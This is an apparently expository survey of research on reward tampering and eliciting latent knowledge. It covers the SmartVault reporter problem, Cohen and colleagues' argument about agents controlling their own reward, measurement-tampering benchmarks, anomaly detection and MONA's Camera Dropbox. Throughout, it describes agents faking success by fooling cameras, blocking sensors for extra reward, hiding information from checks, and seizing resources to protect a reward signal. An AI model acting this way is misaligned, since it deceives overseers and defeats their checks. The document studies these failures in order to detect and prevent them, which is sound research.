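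This planner is much like PlaNet's, but it scores predicted video instead of latent states. In a footnote, Christiano, Cotra and Xu identify it with Everitt and colleagues' defence against function tampering, which does not help against faked input.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu prefer not to rely on adding more and more cameras. They observe that if a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the predictor can forecast the video correctly only if something in its computation reflects the screen. They therefore add a second head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. "Eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to give the answer that the predictor's computation supports.

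The parts correspond closely to those of a robot that plans with a world model:

| SmartVault | Robot with a bin |
|---|---|
| Predictor | World model |
| The predictor's internal computation | Latent state |
| Reporter | A second head that takes the latent state as input |
| Reporter trained on a single question | Reward head ("Is the block in the bin?") |

One appendix describes a closer match, in which the predictor compresses what happens into a vector $z$ and the reporter takes $z$ as input. The reporter trains on vectors inferred after the outcome is on video, but a planner would have to apply it to vectors predicted in advance. DreamerV3's reward head likewise learns from codes that the encoder produces from real frames, then scores codes that the dynamics predictor produces without frames.

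### Two heads with the same training loss

To see what a reporter might learn, Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that both the predictor and the people who label its training data reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which others, and a probability for each node's value given the nodes it depends on. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, computes probabilities for all the others, and outputs its forecast for the rest of the video. A labeller sees the actions and the whole video, and uses a net with different nodes to infer what happened. For example, the predictor's net might have a node for what occupies each point in space, while the labeller's has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack".

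A *direct translator* computes the labeller's nodes from the predictor's. It converts the points in space that the diamond occupies into one of the labeller's categories. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. Both classify the bin as empty if the photograph is clumsy, but if it is convincing, the human simulator classifies the bin as full while the direct translator still classifies it as empty.

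Let $y(z)$ be the direct translator's answer for latent state $z$, and $h(z)$ the human simulator's. For simplicity, suppose that every answer is a definite yes or no and that the penalty $\ell$ is zero when two answers agree. The labels come from people watching the video, so each label equals $h(z_i)$, and a head $f$ has the training loss

$$L(f) = \sum_i \ell\big(f(z_i),\, h(z_i)\big).$$

The human simulator has zero loss on any dataset, so the direct translator can at best match it, and does so only if $y(z_i) = h(z_i)$ in every example, which means that the labellers were never fooled.

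The human simulator can have a much lower loss than the direct translator. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 labelled trials contain flawless photographs that the labellers marked as successes, and that each head gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. On those 20 trials, the direct translator's total loss is $-20\ln 0.01 \approx 92$ nats and the human simulator's is about 0.2. Their losses on the other 9,980 trials are equal.

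Christiano, Cotra and Xu think these errors are manageable. They suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. A learner that needed only 10,000 examples could also tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because its training set would probably contain no errors. They worry more about the tie, because even with perfect labels, the choice between the two heads depends on which one the training process favours.

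### Four remedies

They look for a remedy by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which a bad reporter would do at least as well as the direct translator. One such situation, however unlikely, defeats the proposal.

Better labels could come from someone who knows more than the viewers. In the report's version, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching the video, and then labels the attempt. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit number 9 while a viewer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A head that simulates the viewer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

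The breaker replies with a better simulator, which checks for everything an operator could have thought of. It matches every label but misses tampering that relies on physics no person understands. AI assistants could extend what the operator understands, but training them to explain all of the predictor's knowledge may take far more computation than training the predictor did, so they might still miss some forms of tampering.

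In the bin example, a person who looks into the bin after each trial does the operator's job. With that person's labels, a head that copies the judgments of someone watching the camera feed fails on every convincing photograph in the training set. The head might instead learn to recognise photographs from the arm's movements, and then be fooled by a spoof that the training set did not include, such as a mirror. The bin is still a much easier case than the vault, because anyone can look into the bin, whereas Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) asks for methods that work even if no later action could reveal the tampering.

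Training could penalise complex heads, which might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor. The breaker responds by making the predictor more complicated. If it represents the world as fundamental fields, the direct translator has to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can report how many people are in a room. At some point this becomes more complex than simulating a person, because the model of the person stays the same.

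A penalty on computation could favor the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed what happened and the translator can look it up, while the simulator has to reason from the video. But here too, translation takes more computation if the predictor is large enough. With $10^{13}$ nodes, even a quick look at each of the relevant ones could take longer than human-style reasoning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu regard this counterexample as weaker than the others, because a clever choice of training questions might make simulation too slow.

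"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a penalty for using results that the predictor computes late. A direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but a human simulator seems to need the finished video, in case the thief's fake screen later rips and reveals the theft. The counterexample is a thief who disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Disabling the camera settles what people will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen. The same could happen with the bin. If the arm hangs up the photograph at step 4 and then tries to deliver a real block at step 12, a head can predict the viewer's verdict eight steps before it can predict the outcome.

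If two latent states lead to the same video but only one involves a theft, the human simulator must give the same answer for both. The builder could therefore reward heads whose answers vary with the latent state even when the video does not. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) points out that a head can earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Suppose a person looking at an odd frame would give a 30% chance that the bin is empty. The head can treat some arbitrary part of the latent state as a random number and report "empty" for 30% of the latent states behind that frame. Its answers then match the person's estimate but are unrelated to whether the bin is empty. The labels cannot correct this, because the training set leaves out questions on which people are unsure.

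The prize contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu worked, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples already on the list. ARC then found new counterexamples to the winning proposals. The sensitivity proposals received only honourable mentions.

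The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI, for example one that guesses the predictor's internal activations. Random-looking answers would be hard for that AI to use. But a reporter could hide information in the wording of its answers, or in answers that nobody can check, such as ones about the dark side of the moon. A reward head outputs only a score, but it could presumably hide information in the last decimal places.

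Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it appears between two camera frames. The human simulator reports a theft each time until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly reports that all is well. The direct translator's answer hardly changes, because the events themselves are nearly the same each time. ARC's counterexample is a predictor whose internal representation is discontinuous. For instance, if it stores facts as sentences, a change as small as inserting the word "not" greatly changes what the representation means.

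### Whether translation is easier in practice

These counterexamples are all hypothetical, and the prize announcement says that such cases "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They say that many people who are optimistic about AI safety expect this. They study the worst case anyway because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

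Some of the worst-case assumptions look far-fetched for a present-day robot. The complexity and computation counterexamples need a predictor much larger than a person's model of the world, and a world model trained on videos of one arm and one bin is nowhere near that size. ARC's list of hard features also includes undetectable tampering that has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering, but a flawless photograph and a clumsy one have a lot in common, including the arm's movement to fetch them.

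However, a reward head can copy a labeller's verdict on one question without simulating a whole person. It only has to recognise a frame with a block in the bin, and the reconstruction loss already makes the latent state represent that at every step. So for a simple visual task, the rule based on appearance also takes little computation, and it isn't obvious that translation takes less.

A small calculation shows how the two rules can mix. Suppose that a head adds up weighted features of the latent state and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. One feature is 1 when the bin looks full. Another is 1 when the edges of a photograph are visible. A third records the memory of a photograph being hung up, and has the value $s$ when the memory is present and 0 otherwise. The training data contain real successes, empty bins, and clumsy photographs correctly labelled as failures,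 so visible edges and the memory always occur together. At each step of plain gradient descent, the memory's weight then changes by $s$ times as much as the edges' weight. If both start at zero,

$$w_{\text{memory}} = s\, w_{\text{edges}}.$$

A clumsy photograph changes the sum by $w_{\text{edges}}(1 + s^2)$. A flawless one has no visible edges and changes it by only $w_{\text{edges}}\,s^2$, which is a fraction $s^2/(1+s^2)$ of the clumsy photograph's penalty. If the trained head scores a real success 0.99 and a clumsy photograph 0.01, the results are as follows.

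| Strength of the memory, $s$ | Share of the penalty | Score of a flawless photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.02 |

All three heads fit the training data equally well and differ only in how prominently the latent state stores the evidence. DreamerV3's loss gives much more weight to reconstructing the frame than to storing a memory of the photograph, which suggests a small $s$ and a head close to the human simulator. Training on flawless photographs with correct labels would remove the correlation between edges and memory, and so increase the memory's weight.

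Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that if they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many heads with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any head reported tampering. A head that reports tampering no person would have noticed probably did not learn to do so by copying people. Training many heads helps only if at least one of them uses the evidence of tampering. In the calculation above, a hundred heads trained from zero weights on a latent state with $s = 0.1$ would all miss the photograph.

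### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later recast the vault problem as noticing when a model predicts a safe-looking diamond for an unusual reason. In the 2025 series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC for a little over a year, described becoming sceptical of the approach.

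By 2026 the vault problem was no longer central to ARC's work. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has concentrated instead on using a network's weights to estimate what it will do, without running it on sample inputs. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does.

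*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) sets out a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better training loss from those predictions. For a reward head, such an explanation would show whether its high scores for full bins come from the block or from the picture. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true and the second is probably false. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

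### An agent that investigates its own reward

In the SmartVault, people train the reward head, and the AI does not influence what the head learns. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a similar ambiguity for an agent that must itself infer where its reward comes from.

Cohen and Hutter's article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, illustrates the idea with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, and that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.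 The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

No experiment could have shown that the reward depends on the outcome rather than its appearance, because the reward does arrive through the camera. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the agent can never separate the message from what the message is about.

Whether the experiment is worth its cost depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability $p$, that controlling the camera would add $g$ to its reward at each of $N$ later steps, and that the experiment costs $c$ in lost reward. The experiment pays if $pgN > c$, that is, if

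$$p > \frac{c}{gN}.$$

If the box shows 0.6, then $g = 0.4$. With $c = 1$, an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead should experiment if $p$ is above 0.25%, and one that looks 10 steps ahead should experiment only if $p$ is above 25%.

The full argument, which ends with the agent taking control of the world's resources to protect its camera, rests on six assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates them roughly as follows:

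1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. The experiment is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, some course of action open to the agent can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest it can win.

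Only the first four assumptions concern whether the agent comes to prefer the sensor to the outcome, and Cohen discusses how they might fail. An agent that has only ever played chess may well violate the third, since "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the computer running the game. The fourth fails for an agent that plans only a short way ahead, and for one that no longer receives reward, because it has no reward to test its hypotheses against. Such an agent would maximise a weighted average of the reward under the two hypotheses. In the bin example, it might put the block in the bin and then hang up the photograph.

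Critics have objected that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not try to maximise reward. As Cohen reports their view, reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming its goal, much as people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks well without trying to maximise reward. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what earns reward in each and then pursue it. Cohen considers people a poor comparison because many of their desires are innate.

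The video-game example shows that some capable agents must reason about where their reward comes from. It is less convincing for agents trained on one fixed task, which may never need to. Either way, the objection is weak against planners like PlaNet's, because the designers programmed them to search for high predicted reward. For these planners, the open question is whether the predicted reward depends on the block itself or on the picture.

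An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes an agent that would not run the experiment. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. Suppose one model ties reward to the camera image and another ties it to the operators' satisfaction. The photograph scores 0.95 under the first and 0 under the second, while carrying the block scores 0.7 under both. An agent that gives the camera model 80% probability and averages the two models' predictions scores the photograph 0.76 and chooses it. The pessimistic agent scores the photograph 0 and carries the block. This protection lasts because the agent never gathers the evidence that would rule out the second model, but it requires that model to be among the plausible ones from the start.

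### How the two ambiguities differ

In both arguments, past data fit an intended rule as well as a rival rule that refers to something closer to the sensor. The arguments differ in what can decide between the rules.

| | Head trained on human labels | Agent's hypotheses about its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Score whether the block is in the bin | Reward depends on whether the block is in the bin |
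| Rival rule | Score what a person would conclude from the video | Reward depends on what the camera shows |
| What separates them | A spoof that would fool viewers, with a label from someone who knows better | An experiment by the agent |
| Which rule the new evidence favours | The intended one | The rival |

Cohen's essay connects the two in a discussion of training a classifier to recognise true statements. The classifier could learn any of three rules from the labels: the statement is true, a person would judge it true, or someone presses the key that marks it as true. The first two correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator, and the third to the camera hypothesis. A single labelling mistake counts against the first rule, as it did in the SmartVault. Cohen also considers accepting a statement only if every plausible rule accepts it. But one plausible rule accepts only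 obvious and familiar statements, so the system could say almost nothing new. A reward head built on the same principle might give no reward for a block delivered in an unfamiliar way.

Only the first ambiguity matters for a planner whose reward head no longer changes. Dreamer 4, for example, can exploit whatever rule its reward head has learned from the recordings, but it can't change that rule by experimenting.

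An agent that keeps learning on a real robot is exposed to both, even if it forms no explicit hypotheses about its reward. If DayDreamer's gripper happened to close on something else as wide as a ball, the arm would receive the +1 for a grasp, and the reward head would train on that example as a success. Ordinary retraining would then move the head towards the sensor reading, as the experiment with the paper would. If a person inspected each attempt and entered the reward by hand, they would label the same accident a failure, and retraining would move the head towards the outcome. A more capable agent could still hypothesize that reward comes from the keyboard on which the inspector types, but it would have to get control of the keyboard to exploit this, and putting a photograph in front of the lens would bring no reward.

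## Experiments on telling real from fake success inside a model

The counterexamples to ELK proposals show that a head could learn to predict the appearance of success instead of the actual outcome, but they don't show how often this happens. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments on this question in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built datasets in which they knew which successes were fake, and withheld that information during training.

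Roger and colleagues use language models, but the problem has the same parts as the robot's. A predictor learns to forecast the results of several checks, which they call measurements. A second head then has to tell real successes from fake ones using the predictor's activations, the internal numbers that serve as its latent state.

### Four datasets with hidden fakes

The first dataset is a Python version of the SmartVault. Each example is a short program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. Code for a "protector" runs first, then code for a "robber". The program then checks whether the vault's shiniest item is as shiny as a diamond, whether its hardest item is as hard as a diamond, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond, makes the shine check always use the diamond's value, and makes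 the vault always print that it contains a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass.

The other datasets are less like the vault:

- In *generated stories*, an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline, and sometimes plans to fool the company's auditor instead. The measurements are what the auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking transactions. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and also supplied the measurements and the true answers.
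- In *text properties*, a list of rules sets out how to edit a passage, and the question is whether the passage meets the condition of the last rule. If it does, three edits follow, such as adding a reference to a film. The measurements look for traces of these edits, but other rules can leave similar traces.
- In *function correctness*, the measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests of a short program. A fake success is a wrong program that passes them all.

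Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. Roger and colleagues imagine an AI that first imitates people, so its overseers understand what it is doing, and later learns from reward. For the robot, the trusted part could be trials from before it learned to reach for the photograph.

The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples, half of them with the diamond still in place. Of its 20,000 untrusted examples, 40% are real successes, 10% are fake successes, 35% fail all three checks and 15% pass some but not all. Whoever trains the head knows the measurements for every example, but not which of the 10,000 untrusted successes are fake.

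Roger and colleagues score a head $f$ by the chance that a random real success gets a higher score than a random fake one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(f(z_{\text{real}}) > f(z_{\text{fake}})\big).$$

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A perfect head scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. A head that responds only to the measurements also scores 0.5, if ties count as half, because every fake success passes the same checks as a real one.

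### Five ways to train the head

Most of the techniques start with a predictor trained on the measurements from both parts of the data. Roger and colleagues freeze this predictor and train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of its activations. The techniques differ mainly in which examples the probe trains on and what it learns to predict.

The simplest probe is trained on trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive. These examples include no fakes, so a probe that tracks the diamond fits them as well as one that tracks the measurements.

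A second probe uses failed fakes, which fool some measurements but not others. If the vault prints "Diamond" but contains nothing as hard as a diamond, something has probably interfered with the printing. The probe learns to distinguish the 3,000 untrusted examples with mixed measurements from the 5,000 trusted ones. Roger and colleagues hope it will also recognise successful fakes, because their activations may resemble those of failed ones. If the robot's bin stood on a scale, a photograph in front of the camera would make the bin look full, but the scale would show the weight of an empty bin. A probe trained on such trials might also detect trials in which the arm both blocked the camera with a photograph and put a stone on the scale.

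The third probe is meant to detect unusualness. It is trained to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look the least like trusted examples. The vault data contain 2,500 trusted successes, 8,000 untrusted real ones and 2,000 fakes. If trusted and untrusted real successes had identical activations, the best probe would give each of them a probability of 2,500/10,500, or about 0.24, of being trusted, and any fake it could recognise a probability of 0. But if untrusted real successes also involve unfamiliar actions, the probe can recognise them as untrusted too, and the gap between their scores and those of the fakes shrinks.

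A fourth technique removes information about the measurements before training. Let $d$ be the average activation over untrusted examples that pass every check, minus the average over untrusted examples that do not, and let $n = d/\lVert d \rVert$. The technique replaces each activation $z$ with

$$\pi(z) = z - (z \cdot n)\,n$$

and then trains a probe on the trusted data.

To see why this can work, suppose that the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if all the checks pass, and the second is 1 if the diamond is really there. In the vault's untrusted data, 80% of apparent successes are real, so $d = (1, 0.8)$. Removing $d$ leaves only the position along the direction perpendicular to it. A real success is at 0.16, an empty vault that fails the checks is at 0, and a fake is at −0.62. The probe learns from the trusted data that higher is better, so it scores the fake below the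 empty vault that fails the checks.

This technique depends on enough fakes in the untrusted data. With none, $d$ would be $(1, 1)$, and removing it would leave real successes and empty vaults both at 0, so the probe would have nothing to learn. Roger and colleagues found that the technique beat the others on the vault data when fakes were common relative to real successes.

The fifth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, also retrains the predictor. The model still trains on all the data to predict each separate measurement, but when it trains to predict whether every measurement passed, the untrusted examples in which they all did are left out. In the remaining examples, the model can make that prediction from its estimate of whether the diamond is there, without using signs of successful tampering. The technique is meant to make it stop using those signs.

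### Scores and their ceiling

On the vault data, the probe for mixed measurements had an AUROC of 0.93, the probe for unusualness had 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning had 0.89. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning, which dropped the untrusted successes from training altogether, reached 0.90, so the reasoning behind the full technique probably doesn't explain its score.

Roger and colleagues also trained heads on the true labels to provide a ceiling for comparison. A linear probe trained this way shows how much information about the outcome a linear probe can extract from the activations. Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique comes close to this ceiling and in another that four do. Since no score can exceed 1, the best technique is at most 0.07 below the ceiling. However, it still ranks about 7 pairs in 100 in the wrong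 order, while a head with a score near 1 would misrank almost none.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites slightly different figures for the original mixed-measurements probe, 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories. The table combines these figures with the results from Roger and colleagues. The simple baselines in the table fine-tune the whole model on measurements, without any of the five techniques.

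| Dataset | Best result without true labels | Compared with training on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | 0.93 to 0.95, mixed-measurements probe | At most 0.07 lower |
| Generated stories | 0.86, mixed-measurements probe | Well below a ceiling close to 1 |
| Text properties | Mixed-measurements probe, above the baselines | Clearly lower |
| Function correctness | Simple baselines, which no technique beat | Much lower |

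The last two datasets are harder partly because mixed measurements are poor evidence of tampering. A wrong program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering. The predictors were also weaker. On function correctness, the model predicted whether all the tests would pass with an AUROC of only 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the checks in the vault.

On the stories, the probes trained only on trusted data scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked a fake above a real success. This can happen when a feature that is correlated with success in the trusted data is stronger in the fakes. For example, a head might learn that a clear view of the block means success, and a good photograph might show the block more clearly than the camera normally does. Reversing the head's scores would fix this, but nobody would know to do it without labelled fakes.

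Roger and colleagues left a quarter of the hard vault actions out of the training data, and the techniques worked about as well on programs that used those actions. This suggests that the probes can detect some kinds of tampering that were not in the training data. However, replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters also made little difference. The model may therefore have relied more on patterns in the programs than on an understanding of what the code does.

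The mixed-measurements probe failed on a variant of the stories that included a note with each story on whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Apparently, the probe had learned to predict what the auditor would notice, much as a human simulator would. Training a whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked better, and some versions reached 0.90 to 0.95.

If a robot earns reward whenever its success classifier's score passes a threshold, the classifier must rank real successes above fakes and the threshold must be well placed. Roger and colleagues set a threshold for the vault without using true labels. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the apparent successes and treated the lower-scoring curve as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of fakes, and the mixed-measurements probe let through 3.8%. With an AUROC of 0.93 and two curves of equal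 width, that threshold would also reject about 38% of real successes.

### Two heads that disagree

Training many heads, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggested, helps only if at least one of them uses the evidence of tampering. Daniels and colleagues developed a method, ACE, that trains the heads to differ. Two heads both fit the trusted labels. On unlabelled examples from the untrusted data, the method finds the $k$ on which the first head is already most inclined to predict failure and the second success, and adds the loss

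$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[-\ln(1 - p_1(x_i)) - \ln p_2(x_i)\big],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of success that the heads assign. This pushes the heads further apart on those examples. In the vault data, the checks can pass without the diamond, but tampering never makes them fail while the diamond is there. So the first head, which predicts failure wherever the two disagree, is the one that should track the diamond.

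Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on the vault and the stories. On the vault, it scored within about 0.01 of the mixed-measurements probe, although it used no measurements from the untrusted data. On the stories, it was further behind the probe but still well ahead of the simple baselines. The probe scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, much higher than in 2023. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the initial predictor explain the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. The rise from 0.86 to 0.961 on the stories, for what should be the same technique, suggests that the scores depend heavily on details of training.

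ACE might help against an agent that never leaves failed attempts behind, because it does not need mixed measurements. But its designers have to guess a minimum for how often the heads should disagree, and the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. In the bin example, one head might learn to predict failure whenever the afternoon light falls on the table.

### Success for an unusual reason

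Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, examines how the predictor arrives at its forecast. In the version the Alignment Research Center proposed, researchers start with trials in which every apparent success was real and find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, for why it predicts success in those trials. When the predictor forecasts success for a new input, they test whether the same explanation applies.

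Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that the bin will look full, and let $\mathbb E[f]$ be its average over the trusted trials. For a new input $x^*$, the method measures how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb E[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary among the trusted trials. Suppose that the average is 0.5 and that $f$ normally rises to 1 when the network represents the arm releasing a block over the bin. The photograph also raises $f$ to 1, but through the part of the network that represents objects close to the lens. The normal mechanism then accounts for none of the 0.5 difference, and the method flags the prediction.

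The proposal differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A bin under a new lamp may look unusual even though the network still predicts success for the normal reason, while a photograph held up to the camera can produce an ordinary frame for an abnormal one. The proposal is also strict enough to count it as an anomaly if a robber replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, because the normal reason a diamond stays on camera is that nothing has disturbed it.

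The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which its originators did not have when they made it. Experimenters have mostly used statistical substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested several of these on two language models. Using tasks adapted from Mallen and colleagues, they trained the models to answer correctly when a question came with a name such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it came with a name such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with new names.

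One detector measures how far an activation $z$ is from the trusted average $\mu$:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the trusted activations, so a deviation counts for more in directions where those activations vary little. Another detector measures how isolated an activation is from nearby trusted ones. A more mechanistic kind estimates how much replacing parts of the model's activations with average values would change its answer, then looks for unusual patterns in those effects.

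| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the trusted average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Isolation from trusted activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Isolation, using effects on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Best method with access to unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These AUROC scores are averages over tasks with very different results. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors scored 1.000 for both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, the detectors averaged 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama, no better than guessing, although the models had clearly learned both ways of answering. Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

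The more mechanistic detectors had no consistent advantage, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reaches the same conclusion. So these experiments are little evidence that studying a model's reasons works better than looking for unusual activations. However, they don't test the original proposal, because none of the detectors contains an explanation of the model's normal behaviour.

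Johnston and colleagues also found that some of the detectors' apparent success on the original tasks came from the names. With only Alice and Bob in the data, a detector could do well by recognising an unfamiliar name. Using 16 names of each kind made detection harder on most tasks. A robot's detector could take a similar shortcut if all the trusted trials came from one laboratory or one time of day.

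*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a more recent alternative, which measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a model's output and flags outputs that they do not account for. The main test used image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants to cause wrong answers. The method's average defence rating over seven attacks and four datasets was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating is not an AUROC, so it isn't comparable with the scores above. Functional attribution also outperformed earlier methods on language models whose backdoors were designed to evade activation-based detectors.

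### From text to video

Some of these techniques could transfer to a reward head with little change, because a linear probe works the same way whether its input comes from text or video. But the latent state may lack the information a probe needs. In the vault dataset, the model can use all of the protector's and robber's code when it predicts the checks. A robot's world model may have lost the frames in which the arm hung up the photograph, and no probe on the latent state could then recover them. Training a probe on outcomes that a person has inspected would help show whether this is the problem. If that probe can distinguish photographs from full bins, the latent state contains the evidence, and an ordinary head that fails to distinguish them has learned the wrong rule.

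The number of measurements also matters. Working out whether the diamond is in the vault helps a model predict three different checks. If a robot has one camera and a photograph covers its view, knowing what is in the bin doesn't help predict the next frame. Roger and colleagues argue that a single camera can still count as several measurements, since a poor fake may look wrong in some frames or some parts of the picture. That would give the mixed-measurements probe examples to train on if the robot had tried poor photographs before it found a good one. A robot that has never touched the photograph has produced no mixed examples or complete fakes, whereas the vault's untrusted data included 3,000 of the former and 2,000 of the latter.

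The evidence from vision is less direct. The backdoor results concern single images, as does EleutherAI's finding that standard methods easily detect adversarial images, which contain small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. In both cases the image itself contains something abnormal, such as a trigger, whereas a flawless photograph of a full bin may not.

A planner is also a harder test of a head than these experiments. AUROC measures performance on typical fakes, and Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, without searching for fakes that would escape detection. Suppose a head's scores for real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means the average real success scores 2.3 standard deviations above the average fake. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 independently chosen fakes would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average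 fake, and would outscore about 82% of real successes. With an AUROC of 0.985, it would still outscore about 57%. A planner like PlaNet's, which searches for high scores, would tend to find these high-scoring fakes.

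## Experiments on policies trained against camera-based rewards

The oldest well-known fake in this field comes from OpenAI's 2017 project, where a simulated hand trained in the ordinary way on human comparisons hovered in front of an object and only seemed to grasp it. Raters could not judge depth from the camera's view, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue. The fake was identical to a real grasp in the weakest sense at most, because a clip could fool a person but a record of the hand's and object's positions would have exposed it. OpenAI reported the case as an anecdote, so it shows that training can produce such a fake but not how often.

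### Blocking the camera in a grid world

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a toy version of camera tampering called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a grid, usually four cells by four, that contains two boxes. The grid has a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera at the right end of the bottom row, pointing towards the hole. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, and the episode ends as soon as the camera shows a box going in. The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode doesn't end when the other goes in, so it can push both into the hole.

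Two boxes are worth at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and one box is worth less than 1, so blocking the camera always yields more reward. The designers actually value the first box at +1 and each further one at −1, so two boxes are worth 0 to them. The agent never observes these preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues computed policies with different horizons, meaning the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the whole episode. Their method, MONA, uses a horizon of one step and picks the action that maximises

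$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

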